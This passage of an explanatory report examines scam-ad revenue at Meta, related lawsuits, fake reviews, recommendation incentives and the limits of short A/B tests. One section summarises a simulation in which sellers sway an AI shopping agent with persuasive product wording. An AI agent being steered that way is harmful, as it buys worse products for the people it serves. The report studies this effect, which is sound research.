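The Chinese episode suggests that enforcement matters a lot. The share of revenue from banned ads halved within months, and nothing in the Reuters reports suggests Meta had changed how the auction worked. Google also sells ads by auction, but Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Many scams don't involve ads. Meta estimated that its users faced 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and fraudulent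 listings on Facebook Marketplace, on top of the 15 billion scam ads.

Evidence from Taiwan suggests that optimisation matters too. After the government required platforms to verify the identity of all advertisers, fraudulent ads in Taiwan decreased. But many of the advertisers had targeted several countries, and Meta's experiments showed that its algorithms sent the blocked ads to users elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and staff noted that the harm had moved too. A delivery system that redirects ads to the best remaining audience can therefore undo part of the benefit of stricter rules in one country.

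Verifying every advertiser in the world would prevent this kind of displacement. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to set up and could eventually reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. The company decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures. Stone also said that advertisers Meta considers verified now account for 70% of its revenue.

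The two explanations also overlap, because revenue can affect more than one decision. Software uses bids to choose which ad to show, and managers use forecasts of lost revenue to decide how strictly to enforce the rules. Changing the software to ignore bids wouldn't stop managers from considering lost revenue.

### Lawsuits and the European finding

On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. The state alleges that Meta knowingly profited from fraud while telling the public that it worked hard to prevent scams. It also alleges that Meta's design, targeting and optimisation tools helped advertisers find people likely to respond to scams, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. One ad cited in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran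 in more than 2,000 versions, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. The state wants civil penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it would fight it. The claims have not been proven in court. The complaint draws on the Reuters articles, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures it takes from them. The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about the privacy of users' data.

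Several other plaintiffs have brought similar cases, including the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and Santa Clara County, California, in May. A separate case, brought by Facebook users who say they lost money to fake ads, has reached a federal appeals court. Meta argues that its terms of service did not promise to keep users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

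After an investigation, the European Commission announced on 3 December 2026 its provisional view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads that users in the European Union saw billions of times. The Commission thinks Meta failed to assess this risk properly, to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, and to give users adequate tools for reporting them. It wants Meta to find out who is behind the ads it shows, for instance by verifying advertisers.

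This finding is preliminary, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be almost $10 billion, more than the $1 billion in penalties that Meta anticipated in an internal document.

Stone responded, "We flat out reject this" (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). He said that Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user reported them. Those figures don't include the scam ads that Meta missed. Taiwan has already fined Meta, but the amount was small, about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations of its law.

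### Fake reviews that outlast their removal

Online shops can reward fraud even without selling ads, because their recommender systems learn from ratings and purchases, and a dishonest seller can pay for both. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) searched public data for signs of organised reviewer recruitment. They estimate that nearly one in five of Amazon's five-star reviews in a large 2023 dataset belonged to groups with strong signs of coordination. Among those from verified purchases, the share was about one in eight. Some reviews in these groups may be genuine.

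Deleting fake reviews may not undo their effects. *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Reviews on Product Recommendations* (Adamopoulos, 2024) found in simulations that fake reviews continued to distort recommendations long after a platform had detected and removed them all. Without a recommender system, removing the reviews might have been enough to undo their effects in the long run.

In an invented example of how this could happen, a seller buys 50 fake reviews for a poor kettle, the system recommends it to more shoppers, and 200 of them buy it. The shop then deletes the fake reviews, but the 200 genuine purchases stay in the data, so the system still treats the kettle as popular. Adamopoulos also reduced the problem with a simple correction to the recommendation algorithm.

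A shop has some commercial reason to police fake reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models how Amazon's customers judge products when they suspect that some reviews are fake. It estimates that fake reviews harm consumers, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and ultimately harm Amazon. Most of the harm to consumers comes from misleading reviews that lead them to buy worse products. Mistrust of reviews also leads consumers to make mistakes, but it makes sellers compete harder on price, which largely offsets the harm from those mistakes. Even so, the paper finds that platforms have only a limited incentive to police reviews.

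### When a bad recommendation is profitable

A company can also gain by recommending the wrong product to some customers, even without fake reviews or dishonest sellers. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) analyses a company that knows which shoppers a product suits but can't charge different people different prices.

Suppose the product costs the company $75 and has 100 potential buyers. Eighty are flexible and value it at $80. The other 20 are picky. The product is worth $110 to the ten it suits and $30 to the ten it doesn't, and no picky buyer knows in advance which group they are in. The table compares three strategies.

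| Strategy | Price | Buyers | Company's profit | Total gain to company and shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only good matches | $80 | 90 | $450 | $750 |
| Also recommend it to six bad matches | $80 | 96 | $480 | $480 |
| Sell only to picky shoppers with a good match | $110 | 10 | $350 | $350 |

The second strategy is the most profitable. Six people pay $80 for something worth $30 to them, and their combined loss of $300 cancels out the $300 that the ten good matches gain. The company can't fool more than six people. With ten good matches and six bad ones, the product is worth exactly $80 on average to a picky shopper who gets a recommendation. A seventh bad match would bring that average below the price, and picky shoppers would ignore the recommendation.

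In the model, shoppers know how often the company recommends bad matches, so recommending them isn't fraud in the usual sense. The result also depends on there being many flexible shoppers. If more than about 27% of the shoppers in this example were picky, the company would earn more by raising the price to $110 and recommending the product only to people it suited.

This is why a ban on bad recommendations can backfire. With 20 picky shoppers, a ban would move the company to the first row of the table, which is the best outcome. With 26, the company would instead raise the price to $110 and sell only to the 13 good matches. The 74 flexible shoppers would get nothing, and the total gain would fall from $474 to $455.

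### Products that look better than they are

Shoppers in that model understand what the company is doing. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens when they don't. Some low-quality products in its model are "glossy", meaning that users see no sign of a problem for a while. A subscription with hidden costs might be an example. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and bad news then arrives at a rate γ, so a user who keeps buying takes an average of 1/ρ + 1/γ to find out. If bad news takes an average of one week to arrive once the gloss has gone, a user finds out after about two weeks when the gloss lasts a week, and after just over a year when it lasts a year.

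A platform with data on many similar customers can tell which products are glossy. Suppose that 50 of 100 products are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad but not glossy. If the platform avoids the glossy ones, two-thirds of the rest are good, instead of half. But it may earn more by promoting the glossy ones, because customers won't notice the poor quality for some time.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge helps users if gloss wears off quickly and harms them if gloss wears off slowly. In the second case, having more products makes users worse off, because the platform has more glossy products to choose from. These results assume that users don't realise how much the platform knows. If they did, they would be more suspicious of its recommendations.

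### Ranking by bids or by quality

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market with a platform, six sellers and an AI agent that shops on people's behalf. The platform can choose how much to weigh sellers' payments against the quality of their products. The agent tends to choose products near the top of a list, and persuasive wording in their descriptions also sways it. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error which strategies earn them the most.

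Affonso measured consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and sellers didn't try to manipulate the agent. When only the platform learned, it learned to favour high bidders, and consumer surplus fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, consumer surplus rose by almost 10%, because better sellers had larger profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When both learned, consumer surplus fell by 37%.

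Affonso then fixed the weight on bids and let the sellers adapt. At every weight from 0 to 0.67, their manipulation still raised consumer surplus, by 7–9%. When the platform ranked purely by bids, manipulation reduced it by 69%. In this market, even a modest weight on quality was enough to keep manipulation from harming consumers.

The result may not carry over to people who shop for themselves. The agent in the simulation follows a fixed formula based on the measured biases of language models, and most of the harm comes from its preference for products at the top of the list. The simulated platform also knows exactly how good each product is. In a real auction, a fraudster tries to make a scam look like a good product, so giving quality more weight helps only if the platform can tell the difference.

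## What does a short A/B test fail to measure?

Worse results can raise a company's revenue. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the broken version appeared to be an improvement.

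People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, which were now more relevant by comparison with the other results. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

The error becomes visible when the number of queries is split into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

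The total number of queries on Bing is the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session. A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test can't measure how a change affects the number of users, because the platform itself decides how many go into each group. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied users come back with new questions. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but a fall is ambiguous, since some people stop searching because they have given up. Ideally, Bing would count queries per task, but it counts them per session because its logs don't show where one task ends and the next begins.

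Suppose users with the working version have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and users with the broken version have 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries each. Monthly queries per user rise from 20 to about 22, while sessions per user fall by 2%. If the poor results later drive away a tenth of the users, Bing ends up with slightly fewer queries than it started with.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. But a platform can misjudge a change even with a sensible metric, because of when it measures, whom it measures and what else the change affects.

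### Novelty and user learning

People may click on a new feature out of curiosity. This novelty effect makes a change look better than it will turn out to be. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on the MSN home page open in a new tab, surprised users tried it several times. The effect on clicks then shrank but stayed positive, and Microsoft kept the change. A primacy effect makes a change look worse than it is. For example, when a site moves its menus, experienced users are slower until they get used to the new layout.

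Many apparent trends are due to chance. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which both groups had the same version of the site. The measured effect still started below zero and climbed for four days, so a team might have expected it to turn positive by the sixth. Results from the first few days rest on little data and swing widely. If a change has no effect, the first day's result still has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. As more data come in, the running average drifts back towards zero, which looks like a trend.

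User learning, the gradual change in behaviour as people find out what a service now offers them, takes longer to appear than novelty effects. For example, people who see many poor ads can develop ad blindness and stop paying attention to ads at all. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) isolated user learning in Google's search ads by showing two groups different ads, often for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. A short test therefore overstates the revenue from a change that brings worse ads, because people have not yet learned to ignore ads, and understates the revenue from a change that brings better ones.

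Another bug at Bing gave some users a very bad experience, and the behaviour they learned from it outlasted the bug: their use of the site still hadn't fully recovered three months later. This can also spoil later experiments if a platform reuses the same groups of users, because the next test compares people who remember the bug with people who never saw it.

### An effect that turns negative on day 22

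Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's search ads. In each case, people's willingness to click on ads moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. A general formula for such a curve is:

effect(t) = L + (S − L)exp(−kt)

Here S is the initial effect, L is the long-run effect, t is the time in days, and k sets how fast the effect moves from S to L. The half-life, the time the effect takes to get halfway from S to L, is 0.693/k days.

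Suppose a ranking change raises daily use by 0.4% at first but eventually lowers it by 0.6%, and the gap between the current effect and the final one halves every 30 days. The second column of the table gives the effect on a single day, and the third gives the average effect over the test up to that day.

| Day | Effect on that day | Average since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.25% | +0.32% |
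| 14 | +0.12% | +0.25% |
| 22 | 0.00% | +0.18% |
| 30 | −0.10% | +0.12% |
| 60 | −0.35% | −0.06% |
| 180 | −0.58% | −0.36% |

A 14-day test would show a gain of about 0.25%, and the team would probably release the change. Eight days later the effect would turn negative. Running the test for six weeks wouldn't necessarily help, because the average effect stays above zero until about day 49. The team would have to look separately at the most recent days, which contain less data.

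The downward slope in the first two weeks is not much of a warning either, because a harmless novelty effect that starts at +0.4% and fades to zero with a half-life of about eight days would look nearly the same. Over the first 14 days, its curve never differs by more than about 0.03 percentage points from the curve for the change that permanently reduces the platform's daily use by 0.6%. That difference is far smaller than the standard error of 0.21% in the earlier example with a million people in each group.

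The numbers are invented, and the formula does not imply that effects usually change sign. If S and L are both positive, a short test gets the direction of the effect right and only its size wrong.

### Why lost users are hard to see

Retention responds more slowly than clicks do. Practitioners told Sigerson and colleagues that a change to content ranking can take around a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily active users. Suppose a change has no immediate effect on this number but will eventually lower it by 0.6%. With a half-life of 30 days, the average loss over a seven-day test is only about 0.05%, which a platform could easily attribute to chance. A short test therefore understates slow retention effects, good or bad. If a change raises clicks at once but gradually drives people away, the test captures nearly all of the increase in clicks but little of the loss of users.

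Subscription services have a further difficulty, because many customers can show their dissatisfaction only at their monthly renewal, and few do so in any one month. In *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, a review of field tests, Jannach and Jugovac (2019) note that Netflix loses so few subscribers that it is hard to attribute differences in cancellations to a change in the algorithm. If 2% of subscribers normally cancel each month and a change raises this to 2.02%, a group of a million people will have 200 extra cancellations. Chance alone typically produces a difference about that large between two groups of a million.

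For some metrics, running the test longer doesn't make the estimate more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found this for sessions per user. Over a month, new people kept entering the test, which should have reduced the uncertainty. But the differences between frequent and occasional visitors grew faster than the average number of sessions, and the two trends almost cancelled out. To detect a smaller effect on this metric, a platform needs to include more users each day rather than run the test longer.

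A metric averaged over only active users can rise even when the total falls. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 people each. In the control group, everyone stays and clicks on 10 ads. In the treatment group, 100 people leave and the remaining 900 click on an average of 10.5 ads each. Clicks per active user are 5% higher in the treatment group, but total clicks are 5.5% lower.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a case like this in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*. They took 14 days of click data from 41,768 users and added the assumed effects of showing an ad between videos. In the simulation, people click on the ad at first and then ignore it, and some leave in annoyance. The average effect on clicks was +0.32 in the first week and +0.02 in the long run among people who stayed. When the researchers also counted the people who left,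 the effect on all future clicks was −0.70. They chose the rate at which users left, so the simulation shows how this error can arise but not how common it is.

### Who gets into a test

A test includes only people who open the app while the test is running, so it over-represents frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors.

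A short A/B test gives too much weight to frequent users, because they are more likely to visit while it runs. Suppose that 100 of a site's 200 users visit daily, and that 50 of the other 100 visit on the day of a one-day test. If a change leads the daily visitors to view one more post per visit and the others to view 1.5 fewer, the test shows an average gain of about 0.17 posts per visit, but the average across all 200 users is a loss of 0.25.

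In this example a week is enough to correct the problem, because almost everyone visits at least once. But many people on real platforms visit much less often. Someone who opens the app on one day in 30, on average, has a 38% chance of appearing in a 14-day test. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a platform has to double the length of a test to halve the bias. They also simulated 14-day tests with users whose chance of visiting on a given day was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that the usual estimate of the effect per user was about 7% too high.

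That simulation assumes the change doesn't alter how often people visit. Changes that do alter it matter most for retention, and they also affect who will be using the platform a year later.

### When some users leave faster than others

A platform's current users are mostly people it already serves well, because the others have left. In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, Ma (2024) proves that this skew can make a harmful change look good on two metrics at once.

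Suppose that a million people join a video platform every month. The recommender suits half of them well, and they finish 75% of the videos it shows them. The other half finish only 25%. People also differ in loyalty, for reasons that the platform can't observe. The chance that someone leaves in a given month is:

chance of leaving = (1 − q)(1 − e)

Here q is the share of videos the person finishes, and e is their loyalty, which is 0.75 for half of each group and 0.25 for the rest. A loyal person whom the recommender serves well has a 6.25% chance of leaving each month and stays for 16 months on average. A less loyal person whom it serves badly has a 56.25% chance and stays for less than two months on average. As a result, the well-served half makes up three-quarters of the people on the platform at any time.

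A developer then tests an algorithm that raises q from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the poorly served group but lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the other.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first month | New algorithm, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of videos finished | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Users who leave each month | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Total users if everyone has this algorithm | 7.11 million | 7.14 million | 6.86 million |

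In a one-month test of a new algorithm, people finish more videos and fewer of them leave. If the platform then gives the algorithm to everyone, its user numbers grow for two months and stay above their old level until the seventh month, but eventually settle 3.5% below it.

The benefit arrives first because poorly served people come and go quickly, so their numbers soon reach a new level. The loss builds more slowly. The monthly chance that a loyal, well-served person leaves rises only from 6.25% to 7.4%, which is hard to notice at first but shortens their average stay from 16 months to 13.5.

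This reversal requires an unusual combination of effects. With these starting values, the poorly served group's proportional gain has to be more than nine times the other group's proportional loss, and here it is twelve times. The model also assumes that new people arrive at a steady rate and that the platform otherwise stays the same. Ma points out that many real platforms change so often that they may never reach a steady state. A short test can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it mostly misses the benefits of a change that slightly improves things for long-staying users.

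### Friends and creators

People who comment less give their friends fewer reasons to open the app. Some of those friends are in the control group, so that group's activity also falls, and the difference between the groups understates the total effect.

Suppose a change directly reduces a person's activity by 1%, and by another 1% if all their friends have the change too. In a test with half of all users, activity falls by 1.5% in the treated group and by 0.5% in the control group. The measured effect is −1%, but the effect of a full launch is −2%. A smaller test would still measure −1%, because when only a few people have the change, few of their friends do.

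A test on viewers also doesn't measure how creators respond or, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out, how advertisers and publishers react. During the test, creators haven't yet supplied more of what the new ranking rewards, so a ranking that rewards bait looks better than it is, and one that rewards good work looks worse.

This also affects experiments that switch ranking off. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, an essay by a former employee of a social media company, describes an internal report on such a test. People without ranking spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, which the report presented as proof that ranking was good. The essay argues that ranking had already shaped the supply of posts for years. When an algorithm picks out the best posts, creators aren't penalised for publishing many mediocre ones. Users who lose the algorithm have to scroll past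 all of them, but creators might never have published so many in a world without ranking. Tests lasting a few weeks may therefore exaggerate the value of ranking. The essay doesn't estimate by how much, and chronological feeds also had problems with spam.

### Two algorithms that share their data

An A/B test of two recommendation algorithms is meant to show how each would perform alone. But both usually train on data from all users, so each also learns from users assigned to the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

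Suppose the existing algorithm uses some of its recommendations to try out new videos, and people click on 9% of what it shows them. A new algorithm recommends only videos that have already done well. During the test, it can recommend the best of the new videos that the existing algorithm has tried out on the control group, and people click on 10% of its recommendations. After the launch, no algorithm is trying out new videos, and the figure falls to 8%, one percentage point lower than before the change.

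In Brennan and colleagues' model, if both algorithms can use the data equally well, the direction of the A/B test's error depends on which one produces more useful data. If the old algorithm does, the test overstates the benefit of the new one. If the new algorithm does, the old one also benefits from that data, so the test understates the difference between them. An ordinary test can therefore discourage a platform from trying out more new content, even when doing so would be worthwhile.

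In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, the worst cases exaggerated the rate at which people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. There is also some evidence from an experiment on a real recommender system, which boosted recently published content in a quarter of countries. In the other countries, people engaged with more of this content where their tastes were closer to those in the treated countries. This suggests that data had leaked from one group to the other, but it is a correlation between countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof.

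A platform can train each algorithm only on data from its own group. But then both train on less data than they would after a launch, which may reduce one algorithm's performance more than the other's. The platform can also assign whole countries or clusters of similar users to each algorithm, though this makes the results less precise.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It stopped the boost for each user once they had received one reminder.

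*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a sample of 200,000 users. About 18% of the treated users got a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign, total use remained 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

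Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender system information it would not otherwise have had. Some people liked celebrity videos more than the system's data suggested, but the system rarely showed them any, so it had little chance to correct the error. The reminders made it show them celebrity videos, people responded, and the system began showing them more videos of related kinds. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations devoted to games was about 4% higher than in the control group, the share for anime was about 2% higher, and the share for books was about 2% lower.

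Two patterns support this account. The categories that gained most were generally those that had already tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. The campaign also didn't change how much people watched live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, so the reminders probably didn't just make people fonder of the app.

People watched a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, which fits better with a system that had become more accurate in general than with another explanation Luo and colleagues considered, that the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrity content. Adverts should have made people more willing to watch celebrity-related videos in particular. The researchers can't completely rule out other explanations.

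The effect is surprisingly large, since the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a person gets each day. If the whole increase came from people who got a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign. To test the explanation directly, the platform would have to stop the recommender from training on some treated users' responses and see whether the effect still lasted. Shared data may also have changed the control group's feeds in the same direction, in which case the true effect was larger than the measured one.

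A one-week test of late-night use would have shown that the reminder campaign had backfired, but not that part of the effect would persist after the campaign was switched off. If the test had counted only how many people watched the reminders, the campaign would have looked like a success.

### What the logs leave out

The experiment measured how long people used the app late at night, but not how well they slept or whether they were glad they had stayed up. As in the earlier examples of unwanted videos and scam ads, a test of any length misses outcomes the platform doesn't record. The results therefore make a change look better than it is if it does unrecorded harm, and worse than it is if it brings unrecorded benefits, such as an earlier night.

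An A/B test can fail to record even some clicks. When a user clicks on a link, the site sends a message to its server to record the click, but some browsers cancel the message as soon as the next page starts to load. Kohavi and colleagues report that Safari sometimes lost more than half of these messages. In one experiment, Bing added code that slightly delayed the next page. Recorded clicks increased, which made the slower page look more engaging, but the delay had only given more of the messages time to arrive.

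A team may also measure only its own part of a site. In a study of Google News that Jannach and Jugovac describe, a new algorithm raised the click rate on recommended stories by about 30% among relatively active users. But those users clicked less on other parts of the page, so the total number of clicks didn't increase.

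## How often does the long-run result reverse the short-run one?

A sign reversal happens when the short-run and long-run effects of a change are opposite, as with the invented ranking change that raised daily use for three weeks and then lowered it for good. Most of the experts at the 2026 workshop didn't think real reversals were common enough to worry about. Sigerson and colleagues searched the public evidence for them and list only five specific examples. One concerns prices on Airbnb, and the table gives the other four.

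| Change | Early result | Late result | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook gives a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms | 1 month: about 0.4% more posts seen | 2 years: lower overall activity | Internal document (early), a reporter's book (late) |
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 3 weeks: watch time 0.5% lower | 3 months: watch time higher than in the holdout | An executive quoted in a business book |
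| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | At first: less time spent | 1 year: more time spent | Facebook's own blog |
| Bing deliberately shows worse search results | At first: more effort per search task | Later: fewer visits | Research paper |

### Changes to quality and relevance

Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms comes closest to a direct test of whether quality helps a platform in the long run. The early result comes from a 2019 internal document, and the later one from a 2023 book by the reporter Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues cite both but don't say how large the later fall was.

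The late loss may have come from users gradually tiring of the clickbait, or from improvements to the feed they were compared against. Companies often keep updating what they are testing during a long experiment. If Facebook improved its quality terms over those two years and withheld the improvements from this group, the group was eventually being compared with users who had a better feed than at the start. Part of the late loss would then come from missing those improvements, not from a delayed reaction to the original change.

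The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, one of the company's engineering executives. He is not a neutral source on a decision that succeeded, but the unflattering early loss makes his account more believable. A team that looked only at watch time and had to decide after two or three weeks would have dropped the change.

The effect of Facebook sending fewer notifications changed over time in a similar way. People spent less time in the app at first, probably because they had fewer prompts to open it. Over the following year, they may have learned that the remaining notifications were worth opening.

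Bing's case is less clearly a reversal, because the early effect was on queries and the later one on visits. People put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often. A team might have seen a gain if it counted queries, but if it had counted visits from the start, it would probably have seen almost no change at first and a loss later, which is a delayed effect rather than a reversal.

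A company that relies on short tests is less likely to discover a reversal when a good change looks bad at first. It would have abandoned YouTube's demotion and Facebook's notification filter, for example, without ever learning of its mistake. If it released a bad change that looked good by some measures, such as Facebook's weaker quality terms or Bing's poor results, it might at least notice the decline.

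### A pricing test that points the wrong way

Airbnb's reversals have a different cause, called lead-day bias. The best price for a night's stay depends on how many days remain until that night, so a pricing tool may set a higher price in advance and a lower one at the last minute.

In a hypothetical market, hosts have 100 nights to sell at $100 each. Guests book 60 of them well in advance and half of the remaining 40 at the last minute, so the hosts earn $8,000. A new tool then raises the price of early bookings to $130 and keeps late ones at $100. Guests now book 40 nights early and half of the remaining 60 late, so the hosts earn $5,200 + $3,000 = $8,200.

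During the first week of a test, however, the nights on sale at the last minute are those left unsold at the old prices. Hosts get $5,200 from early bookings and only $2,000 from late ones, a total 10% lower than before. The eventual gain of 2.5% appears only when the nights left unsold under the new tool come up for last-minute sale. A test that ends before then does not include those sales, so the result can reverse even if guests and hosts learn nothing.

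The workshop's participants also named "hyper monetization" in games, where a company squeezes more money out of its players until many of them leave. They gave no public example with figures.

### Effects that change size but not direction

Long-run effects differ from short-run ones in size much more often than in direction. In an experiment that lasted over a year, Pinterest added badges, which are small marks on an app that signal something new. Daily active users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The badges were still worth having, but a forecast based on the early result would have been nearly three times too high.

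Most workshop participants agreed that such novelty effects are common, but they disagreed about how often these effects change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of every test. Effects can also grow. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the difference grew over more than four months.

The best-documented example of an effect that grows over time comes from Pandora, an internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with breaks of one ad, two ads, or alternating between one and two. A larger control group kept the usual four breaks an hour,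 with an average of 1.5 ads each.

The actual differences in ads heard were smaller than planned because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play and the experiment covered only its phone apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The group with the lightest schedule heard 2.7 ads an hour, and the group with the heaviest heard 5.0.

In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. The relation was roughly linear, with each additional ad per hour reducing listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew slowly and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and by 0.07% at the end.

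Only about 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or stopping altogether. A second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, showed a similar delay. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

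A team at Pandora could have made a bad decision even without a reversal. One more ad an hour, an increase of about 28%, would reduce listening by about 0.6% according to the early estimate and about 2% according to the late one. A manager willing to lose up to 1% of listening in exchange for the extra ads would have approved the change after a month and eventually lost about 2%.

### How Google separates learning from everything else

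Running a test for longer doesn't necessarily reveal what users have learned, because the difference between two groups of Google users also shifts with the seasons and with updates to other parts of the search engine. These shifts can be larger than the effect of learning, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

They avoid the problem by showing both groups the same ads at the end of the experiment, but this produces no result until the treatment is over. So they added a second design that produces a result every day.

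Google usually assigns cookies, the small files that identify a browser, to experiment groups. In the second design, one group of cookies gets the new ads every day for months. Each morning, in effect, Google also draws a fresh group from a large pool that normally gets the old ads, and gives it the new ads for that day only. On any given day, both groups get the same ads under the same conditions, but users in the first group have months of experience with the new ads while those in the second have almost no experience with them.

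For example, if the long-exposed browsers click on 2.85% of ads on day 60 and the newly drawn ones click on 3%, two months of experience have made people 5% less likely to click. A Christmas rush or a new page layout affects both groups alike, so it has little effect on the comparison.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked cookies rather than people, and cookies that survive for three months may belong to unusual users. They doubt that this explains their results, because ad quality predicted how users' behaviour would change, and there is no obvious reason it would also predict an error caused by the cookies. Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had only a handful of results from which to build its models. The effects of changing the page's look were also much harder to predict than the effects of changing the ads.

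### Can more ads mean less money?

In Google's experiments, people's willingness to click moved steadily towards a new level. Even a steady change in behaviour can reverse the effect on revenue. Suppose Google shows more ads and gets 6% more clicks at first. If people gradually become 4% less willing to click, the gain shrinks to about 1.8%. If they become 7% less willing, it turns into a loss of about 1.4%.

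Hohnhold and colleagues write that short tests might support the idea that more ads bring more money, but that the idea is misguided in the long run. They report that Google reduced the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years, and that this was good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures, and other changes over those two years could have contributed. Google's experience therefore suggests that the long-run effect on revenue was the opposite of the short-run effect, but the published evidence doesn't quite establish this.

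Two experiments on Facebook suggest that people tolerate ads surprisingly well. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users in the United States, who installed a browser extension on their computers. For one group, the extension hid most ads, which normally made up about an eighth of what people saw. This cut their ad exposure by 82%, but they spent only 6% more time on Facebook over six weeks.

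The 6% increase could not be distinguished from zero in the main analysis, although versions that gave less weight to a few extreme users found a clear increase. The effect stayed about the same over 19 weeks, so the shorter test would have given a similar result. The extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used Facebook on their phones would still have seen ads there.

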